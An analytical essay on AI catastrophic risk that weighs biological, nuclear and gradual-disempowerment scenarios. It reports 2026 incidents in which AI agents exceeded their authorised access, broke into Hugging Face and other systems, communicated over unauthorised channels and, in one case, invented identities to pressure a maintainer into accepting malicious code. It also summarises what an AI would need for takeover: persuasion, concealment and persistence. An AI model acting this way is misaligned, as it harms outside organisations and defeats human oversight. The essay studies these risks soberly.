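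Nobody has measured either probability. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for the biologists. But if 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since 2015, it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until 2026, so its survival is some evidence against the most pessimistic combination of numbers.

His paper also contains an example that counts against his conclusion. He supposes that a plague would cost a billion dollars to make, and that each of the 2,755 people and families who had that much money has a one-in-a-million chance of making one each year. The median time until someone makes one is then 251 years. If one of them had a 15% chance instead, it would be 4.2 years. That one is human in his example, but the arithmetic would be the same for a machine.

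The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Biologists read the same papers and can use the same software, so a single advance could make thousands of them dangerous at once, and a single good vaccine could make most of them harmless. The danger from all of them also depends on whether a microbe that could end civilisation is possible, which nobody knows. Sotos considers its possibility a reasonable hypothesis that nobody can reject. But if there were an even chance that no such microbe can exist, civilisation would always have a better than even chance of surviving this threat, and its median lifetime would be infinite however many biologists there were. A superintelligence might not act independently of the biologists either, since it could recruit some of them or stop them from acting.

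Sotos considers a world with 50,000 dangerous people both more immediate and more probable than software that aims to kill everyone. He argues that by the time such software exists, the risk from people may already be so high that the software could add little to it. If there were already a 99% chance that biologists would end civilisation within 20 years, the software could raise that chance by at most one percentage point.

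But an earlier danger isn't necessarily a larger one. With his 3,000 biologists, civilisation would have a 94% chance of surviving for 20 years, so it would almost certainly still exist if a superintelligence appeared at the end of that time. With 180,000, the chance would be under 3%, and he would be right to ignore superintelligence. Superintelligence can add to the risk only if civilisation survives until it appears, which is awkward for his advice to concentrate on pandemics. If governments followed that advice and succeeded, the danger from people would fall and superintelligence would account for more of the remaining risk.

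The formula therefore doesn't show that superintelligence is unimportant. Sotos still has a good case, because people with dangerous knowledge already exist, unlike a superintelligence, and better defences against plagues would help no matter who or what made the plague. The strength of his case depends on how many people AI adds to N.

### What AI adds for a novice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions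 and no human guidance. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models of the time, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The study tests almost exactly the view that AI gives an attacker little more than a search engine does, and its results support Narayanan and Kapoor for those models and users. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

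But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect, and Hong and colleagues found some signs of one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

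If AI multiplied the number of people able to end civilisation by 1.4, the 231 years in Sotos's model would fall to 165. A single task in a trial with novices is a poor guide to that multiplier, but the example shows why he worries more about software that helps many people slightly than about one extra malicious mind.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models seems to have been published. The public depends largely on what the companies report about their own newer models.

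### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity, in the company's view, limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *Claude Fable 5* called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 repeated that conclusion "with some uncertainty". These are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is public and blocks risky biological work, while Mythos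 5.1 is available only to vetted users.

CB-1 concerns people roughly like those in the trial, so the company evidently believes that its models have become more useful to such people since mid-2025. But it bases that judgement on tests and expert opinion, and some participants in the trial couldn't keep cells alive even with access to the best AI of 2025.

Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it weakens the policy, because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He also doubts that a shortage of brilliant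 specialists is the only obstacle that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons among its policy changes, which is closer to his description. A model that can significantly help well-resourced attackers might well have reached the old threshold, so "below CB-2" is less reassuring than it was under the earlier wording.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it criticises the company for relying on what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons. It estimates that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on one automated test, so the model's score may understate its ability. The company also let outsiders examine the model for some other dangers before release, but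 disclosed no outside examination for chemical and biological weapons.

Sotos counts only people who already have the necessary skills, so evidence about skilled users bears more directly on his argument. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it could not "assert that they intended harm". One scientist was preparing a grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus, and the company found signs that the work was for a military research body. The scientists had tried to hide the purpose of their research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

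These cases show that experts find the models useful enough to make an effort to get past the safeguards, but not that any of the scientists came closer to making a weapon than they would have without Claude. They also illustrate why defence is difficult in biology, where the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Sotos expects attackers to stay ahead even if defenders have equally good software, because a microbe can spread before anyone has a countermeasure and because an attacker needs only one attack that defenders haven't prepared for.

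### Nuclear weapons

Sotos counts only two people who could each set off a global nuclear catastrophe. He concludes that biotechnology accounts for most of the total risk because so many more people might one day be able to make a plague. This is true only if each of these people has the same chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Two leaders who each had a 0.15% chance per year of starting a civilisation-ending war would be as dangerous as his 3,000 biologists.

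AI could raise that chance without being superintelligent. RAND, the research institute where Guerra works, examined how in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three routes it considered:

- A government deliberately gives AI a part in decisions about nuclear weapons.
- AI deceives the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data, such as a faked warning signal.
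- AI gains control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely by hacking them.

The first route doesn't require a very intelligent machine, only a government that trusts a system that makes mistakes. Marcus fears this about AI in war, and Khlaaf about AI in nuclear systems. In the second, people could supply the intention and use AI to make the forgery convincing. Only the third clearly requires a very capable system, and its ability to break into computers would matter more than a broad range of abilities. Existing safeguards give some confidence, since no unauthorised person has ever launched a nuclear weapon. But safeguards against unauthorised launches don't stop an authorised person who believes a false alarm.

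The RAND team found no plausible way for any of this to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if AI launched all 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. A war on that scale would still be a catastrophe by any definition, and it could easily cause the kind of collapse that Sotos counts as existential.

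### Why extinction is much harder

Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

By the team's figures, a disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave over 800,000 people, and according to Scientific American, a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than that, a disease could spare only about one person in two million. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and someone would have to find them to cause extinction. The team couldn't say whether this was a likely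 route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

The study's clearest extinction threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. That is less than the plastic people produce each year, but an enormous amount to manufacture in secret. The report found it "unclear" how AI would be instrumental in doing so.

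In all three scenarios, the team concluded, an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to keep its actions hidden;
4. the ability to carry on after the people who maintain it were dead.

People with narrow AI could supply the first two themselves, and AI is already good at persuasion. The fourth is the hardest, because power stations and data centres would stop as people died, and the AI would stop while there were still survivors. Human attackers would have a similar problem, because they would have to stay alive and organised long enough to hunt down everyone else, and then die too. To outlast humanity, an adversary would need machines that could run an industrial economy and a goal it kept pursuing for years, but it wouldn't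 need to be better than people at everything.

This is the best reply to Sotos. He may well be right that people with narrow AI are the nearest threat to civilisation, but most of what he describes would leave survivors, and extinction seems to need the capable, persistent adversary that he wants to treat as an afterthought. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser standard than RAND, since it includes futures in which "almost all" humans die. A plague that spared 800,000 people would surely meet that standard, and it might not require a machine with goals of its own.

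A catastrophe that people caused with narrow AI could still lead to extinction. The RAND report points out that a less lethal disease might be enough if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. A small group of survivors would also be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one, so extinction could follow later without anyone having planned it.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the RAND team tried to guess what a much more intelligent mind would do, and gave no reason why such a mind would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair objection, but a commenter pointed out that the reply doesn't include a fourth method either.

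Its better objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered after losing about one in every 8,000 inhabitants in that attack. If an AI could take control of humanity in a similar way, it could later cause extinction by any method and at any pace. RAND's calculations about lethal doses and surviving villages would then matter much less.

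The Dutch surrendered to a German army that was already in their country and could govern it afterwards, but they were free again five years later. To take over in the same way and make it permanent, an AI would have to stay in power against people trying to remove it. It could begin with far fewer deaths than RAND assumed, but it would have to be more capable than anything a terrorist with a chatbot could use.

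## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show

Any AI that took control from people would have to use systems without permission. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories did this. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that up to 700 agents took part but stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

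Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports both findings, and the AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* later put the UK count at 19.

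By 2 October, OpenAI had alerted over 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents had made test edits to Wikipedia that readers never saw, and that their heavy traffic may have caused an outage there in May. The agents had also put 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites and entered Australia's national health data portal, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, according to KPBS's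 *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

In August, Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the real-world harm "negligible; arguably it is zero" in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*. The later disclosures make zero hard to defend, but the known harm is still tiny compared with any catastrophe. People disagree about what we can infer from such small harm.

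### Whether it was a marketing stunt

Some people on social media thought the Hugging Face affair was an advertisement for OpenAI's models. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton calls this "ridiculous" because OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and had law enforcement get involved. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but other evidence also counts against the idea. Hugging Face announced the intrusion itself on 16 July, five days before the two companies publicly attributed it to OpenAI's models. A coalition of 15 states then demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and OpenAI later faced the California lawsuit.

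California also says that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. If that is right, the company kept quiet about more than 50 others, which suggests it was not using the incidents for publicity.

A weaker version of the claim is that OpenAI benefits from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. Martin similarly complains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures dwell unhelpfully on the models' ability to attack. Both points are reasons to be wary of the companies' tone, but both depend on the incidents having happened.

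The limits of the outside review are a better reason for caution. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the behaviour that led to the intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier, so the public has to rely largely on the company's account of how that behaviour began.

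### Accident or negligence

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that some complex systems will have accidents even if their operators make no mistakes. The essay compares the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote only to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control, and within hours it had reached some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network.

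The worm did little lasting damage and led to the founding of the first computer emergency response team. The essay concludes that people should be grateful for accidents that do so little damage, and should learn to respond to escaped experiments rather than prohibit whole categories of them. However, according to the essay, the response network took until about 2005 to build, and there isn't that much time now.

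As the essay acknowledges, Perrow thought that inevitable accidents might instead be a reason to redesign a technology or give it up. The essay argues that a society may decide to live with the accidents because they do less harm than starting again would. This is reasonable for accidents like the Morris worm, but it assumes that the next ones will also do limited harm, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect great harm from a superintelligence.

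This was also probably not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because OpenAI's management was far from flawless. The company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody was watching the agents in real time either.

The computer scientist Cal Newport therefore calls it negligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but that laboratories care less about the damage they do when they believe they are racing towards one. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks the mayhem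 is entirely avoidable.

The evidence for negligence is strong, but Newport's explanation of it is less well supported. He relies on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's plan to sell shares may have played a part. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* quotes Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Many companies have put growth before safety without believing in superintelligence. The UK AI Security Institute isn't racing to build anything, but it also left agents without full real-time monitoring the week after OpenAI's disclosure.

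Newport also gives no reason why the mayhem should stay small. Martin recalls two cyberattacks from 2017 that spread much further than the governments behind them can have intended. North Korea's WannaCry hit British hospitals, and Russia's NotPetya disrupted the shipping company Maersk and closed a chocolate factory in Tasmania. Neither was a catastrophe in the sense of mass deaths, so both fit Newport's forecast. But they show that runaway software can do far more damage than the agents did at Hugging Face, even without superintelligence.

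### Kaplan's objection to the word "agents"

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, also blames "incompetence and negligence". In an interview with Mounk, he says that extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and calls it a "made-up" risk that people have absorbed from films. But he has argued that something like AGI may already exist, and he says that AI products can do a lot of damage.

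Kaplan thinks headlines about a thousand rogue hackers joining forces misdescribe what happened. OpenAI deliberately turned off the models' safety controls, which he considers legitimate in a test, and ran many copies of one program in parallel so each could work on a different problem. In his view, saying that agents "collaborated" and "broke out" attributes intentions to the software that it doesn't have, and distracts from the people who designed a bad test.

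He has a point about the numbers. Seven hundred copies of a program aren't seven hundred independent minds that came to the same decision, so the figure makes the event sound more like a conspiracy than it was. But this isn't very reassuring, because copies of one program share its faults and may all go wrong at the same time. Describing the event in purely mechanical language also doesn't change what the copies did to another company's computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the copies communicated through unauthorised channels, though they weren't supposed to be able to communicate.

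The danger also does not depend on hostile intentions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That fits Kaplan's view, but it fits Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence equally well, because that thesis requires only that access to more systems is useful for the task.

Kaplan and Newport explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI concluded that its models' alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company admitted to both failures, which weakens a reply Kaplan might make, that a company accused of negligence would rather talk about mysterious models.

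Kaplan is right that a break-in to get test answers is not evidence that AI will wipe out humanity. But it also isn't evidence that this outcome is as unlikely as an alien landing, and tracing a fear to science fiction doesn't show that the fear is wrong.

### Level 2 on a scale of loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sees the incidents as signs that could precede a real loss of control. IST's scale for such signs comes from *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which appeared five months before the Hugging Face intrusion. The paper borrows its approach from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed warning signs of an attack. Its seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.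 The level on the scale depends on where these signs appear, how often, and how many appear together.

| Level | Main criteria | Fit with the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Only if the effects on outside systems don't count |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign | IST's choice in August |
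| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real-world incidents, or two or more signs in the same system | Plausible, especially since the autumn |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | In part |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures fail, harm occurs at scale | No |

IST chose level 2 because the agents had affected real systems and the cases shared a sign, the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Others could apply the same criteria and choose a different level. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that none of the summer's incidents occurred in ordinary commercial use, which would favour level 1. In the British case that worried IST most, an agent invented online identities to pressure the person in charge of a software project into accepting malicious code, but the person refused.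 IST finds three of its signs in this case, and the presence of three signs in a single case is among the criteria for level 4.

Verma distinguishes levels 3 and 4 more simply in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), by whether people can still reverse the situation. They could in all these cases, so level 4 seems too high. But now that OpenAI has alerted over 100 organisations, level 3 seems to fit at least as well as level 2.

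The known incidents rate as less serious on scales based on harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) would class them as "deviations", which fall short of the economic damage that American agencies use to identify an event of national importance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* asks whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and at Hugging Face it was neither. Much of the disagreement between Martin and IST arises because he is judging the damage while IST is judging the behaviour.

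A level 2 incident won't necessarily lead to level 3 and eventually level 5, although the numbering makes that progression natural to expect and a gradual loss of control would pass through the lower levels. IST says that the agents were fixed on the task at hand rather than pursuing any broader goal. But according to Reuters, which Platformer quotes, an OpenAI agent left notes that were apparently for future versions of itself, which may suggest a broader goal. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and even notes of that kind could have been a means of completing a task.

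### How much worse it could get

The incidents show that AI far short of superintelligence can act in a coordinated way that nobody intended, against people who had no part in the test, but they don't show that such behaviour could cause a catastrophe.

One reason the harm was small is that the agents were after test answers, and only a few datasets seemed relevant. Agents with a different task might have had a reason to interfere with something more important. Martin argues that rogue agents get too much attention, citing a suspected Iranian attack that same summer that came close to disrupting the water supply in parts of the United States and had nothing to do with AI. But that attack also shows that an intruder doesn't need exceptional intelligence to threaten an essential service.

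Hugging Face was also better prepared than most potential victims because it uses AI in its defences. IST thinks similar intrusions elsewhere could easily have done more damage.

However, the three sets of incidents that IST examined in August shared unusual conditions. Some safety controls were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. None of the agents showed that it could survive a determined attempt to shut it down, which a lasting loss of control would require. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, calls it a major warning shot on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it "might be the last one we get". Her description of it as a warning shot is fair, but the rest is a forecast about more capable systems that the behaviour of these agents can't confirm.

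### What evidence would separate the readings

METR wants investigators to find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. It also wants to know whether the planned remedies would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answers would help to show whether the incidents came from negligence, were normal accidents or were early signs of a loss of control, as would the results of better-run tests:

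- If incidents stop once laboratories monitor their agents properly, even as the models become more capable, Newport and Kaplan were right to blame negligence.
- If incidents continue at careful laboratories but remain small and easy to stop, they are normal accidents.
- If agents resist being stopped, conceal more of what they do or return to the same aim after correction, IST's early signs were the start of a loss of control.

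The UK AI Security Institute has promised to run no more of these tests without live monitoring and a way to stop the agent. Its future results should therefore help establish whether such measures work in practice, which Narayanan and Kapoor's case for audits and monitoring depends on.

California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run again got outside its limits and contacted an external chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. The lack of an automatic stop looks like more negligence, but the episode is also discouraging because the first round of fixes had not prevented the agent's behaviour.

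Simple counts of incidents are less useful. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has British government funding, recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to a machine-written OECD summary, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The total includes cases of systems lying or ignoring instructions, and publicity about Hugging Face may have led people to report more cases.

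Anthropic's figure is more informative because it includes the total number of runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If laboratories published that rate for every new model under the same test conditions, outsiders could see whether the behaviour was becoming rarer. They would still need to examine the agents' reasoning, because a falling rate could also mean that newer models were better at hiding what they did.

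## Catastrophe through the gradual loss of human influence

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had offered them, but AI could also come to run much of society because people keep handing it work, each time for a sensible reason. Several writers think this could end as badly as a takeover, even if no AI planned it and nobody could identify when people lost control.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

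Most writing on AI and extinction describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligence turning on its makers. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative hypothesis alongside it. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. People usually treat these harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and unemployment, as social or ethical problems. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor by itself.

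A superintelligence would be a single cause of catastrophe that could reach every system, and each computer or factory it took over would make it harder to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage the part of society they work in. The damage spreads between parts that depend on one another, and society gets worse at repairing it.

A collapse that took thirty years could be just as permanent as a sudden one, yet some definitions of existential catastrophe exclude it. Toby Ord, a philosopher whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

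A rough calculation shows why slow damage could matter. Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance each year of suffering a shock that brings it down. Its chance of collapse over fifty years is about 5%. Now suppose the shocks get no worse, but society grows so fragile that the yearly chance doubles every ten years. The fifty-year chance rises to about 27%. If people notice the damage after the first doubling and prevent any more, it stays under 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the shock need not involve AI.

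### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040, when AI assistants and agents help to run homes, companies and cities. She calls her scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the harms that have built up by then:

- **Manipulation.** AI tailors propaganda to each person, and someone it has fooled once becomes easier to fool again.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can no longer tell genuine documents from forgeries.
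- **Surveillance and erosion of trust.** Governments watch their citizens, the citizens resist, and the governments respond by watching them more closely.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trading programs amplify one another's errors.
- **Rights infringement.** People who know that AI is monitoring them stop saying what they think.

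These harms make one another harder to fix. A universal basic income might help the unemployed, but companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The United States and China lead rival economic blocs with separate technology and currencies, which makes cooperation harder.

The shock is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of fabricated news have left people too suspicious and divided to help restore order, and AI errors that used to be minor start to disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

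Most of these steps are plausible, but the last one, from a terrible global crisis to an irreversible collapse, has little support. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, and she cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, and the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines and companies distribute them. A worldwide collapse might be harder to recover from because no unaffected region could send help, but that still has to be shown. The RAND team's difficulty in finding a way to kill everyone is also a reason to doubt that a collapse would end humanity.

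Kasirzadeh also allows a weaker interpretation of her idea, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which her scenario supports much better than the stronger one. The scenario requires AI well beyond what companies had in 2026, since its systems maintain and improve themselves with little human help, but it doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything.

### Getting what people can measure

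An earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), gives a better reason why people might be unable to recover. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote it for readers who pictured AI catastrophe as a malicious machine catching its creators by surprise. It describes two problems that could develop while AI spreads through the economy.

Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can try thousands of ways to persuade a man to vote for a candidate and keep the ones that work, but it can't learn in the same way whether his vote will help create the kind of society he wants. As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, those goals may displace the ones people care about. An automated police force with the goal of reducing complaints might suppress them. An investor who wants to change the world might end up with AI advisers that merely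 convince him he is changing it.

At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Later, the systems become too complicated for people to correct without AI, which is also pursuing something measurable. Meanwhile, people are getting richer, and even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

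The other problem Christiano describes is that training might produce systems that seek influence. Like the machine in Bostrom's treacherous turn, such a system would behave well while it depended on people, so developers would find it hard to weed out. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause some automated systems to fail, and others to fail in response. Once society could no longer recover from such a chain of failures, the influence-seeking systems would gain nothing more by cooperating. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, for example if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

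Survivors in Kasirzadeh's scenario face ruins, but nothing is actively stopping them from rebuilding, whereas those in Christiano's also face powerful AI systems that they can't get rid of. This makes it much easier to explain why the catastrophe would be permanent, but it requires much more capable AI. A reader of *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the debate about Christiano's essay, commented that the AI systems even in the quieter half of his story are neither "narrow" nor "non-agentic".

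In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano says he expects potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before the singularity. In his account, a robot takeover might follow the quiet period within about a year. The account is therefore more a description of how people might lose control on the way to superintelligence than an alternative to it. He also thinks the most likely outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

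Even this "gradual" story involves fast economic growth. According to the summary, it assumes the world economy will double in four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate.

### Labour, taxes and consent

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't depend on any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because people have some explicit control over them, through voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and at least grudging consent. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. As AI replaces people, institutions will need them less, and votes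 and purchases may have less influence too.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Income then goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows this path to the point where people can't afford their basic needs. The weakest step in this argument is from losing a job to losing an income, because a government can tax the owners of AI and give the money to everyone else, though it might not.

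A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, and that reason would be weaker if the taxes came from AI companies instead. Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. Several Persian Gulf monarchies live largely on oil and gas, pay their citizens generous benefits and give them little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. So a government can stay accountable without depending mainly on taxes from ordinary work, at least if it was accountable to begin with.

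Even the Gulf monarchies need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces might remove that obstacle without being good at most human work. A dictator could therefore gain a great deal from AI long before it made the rest of the population unnecessary.

Culture has always depended on human minds to create it and pass it on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear with them. When AI writes much of what people read, chooses what they see and keeps them company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit the AI's owners, whether or not they are good for anyone. The evidence for this part of the argument is mixed. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, but most of its effect faded within months.

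Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would find it hard to use one of these systems to protect their place in the others, for example by voting for taxes on AI or insisting on human service as customers. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, and each success will give those companies more money to do it again. They say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this, and that making every AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

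That last claim separates their argument from the fear of misalignment, in which a machine acts against its makers' wishes, as in the paperclip example. People in general could lose their influence even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that superintelligence could kill people sooner and more dramatically, but thinks gradual disempowerment would remain a major danger in a world that survived those threats.

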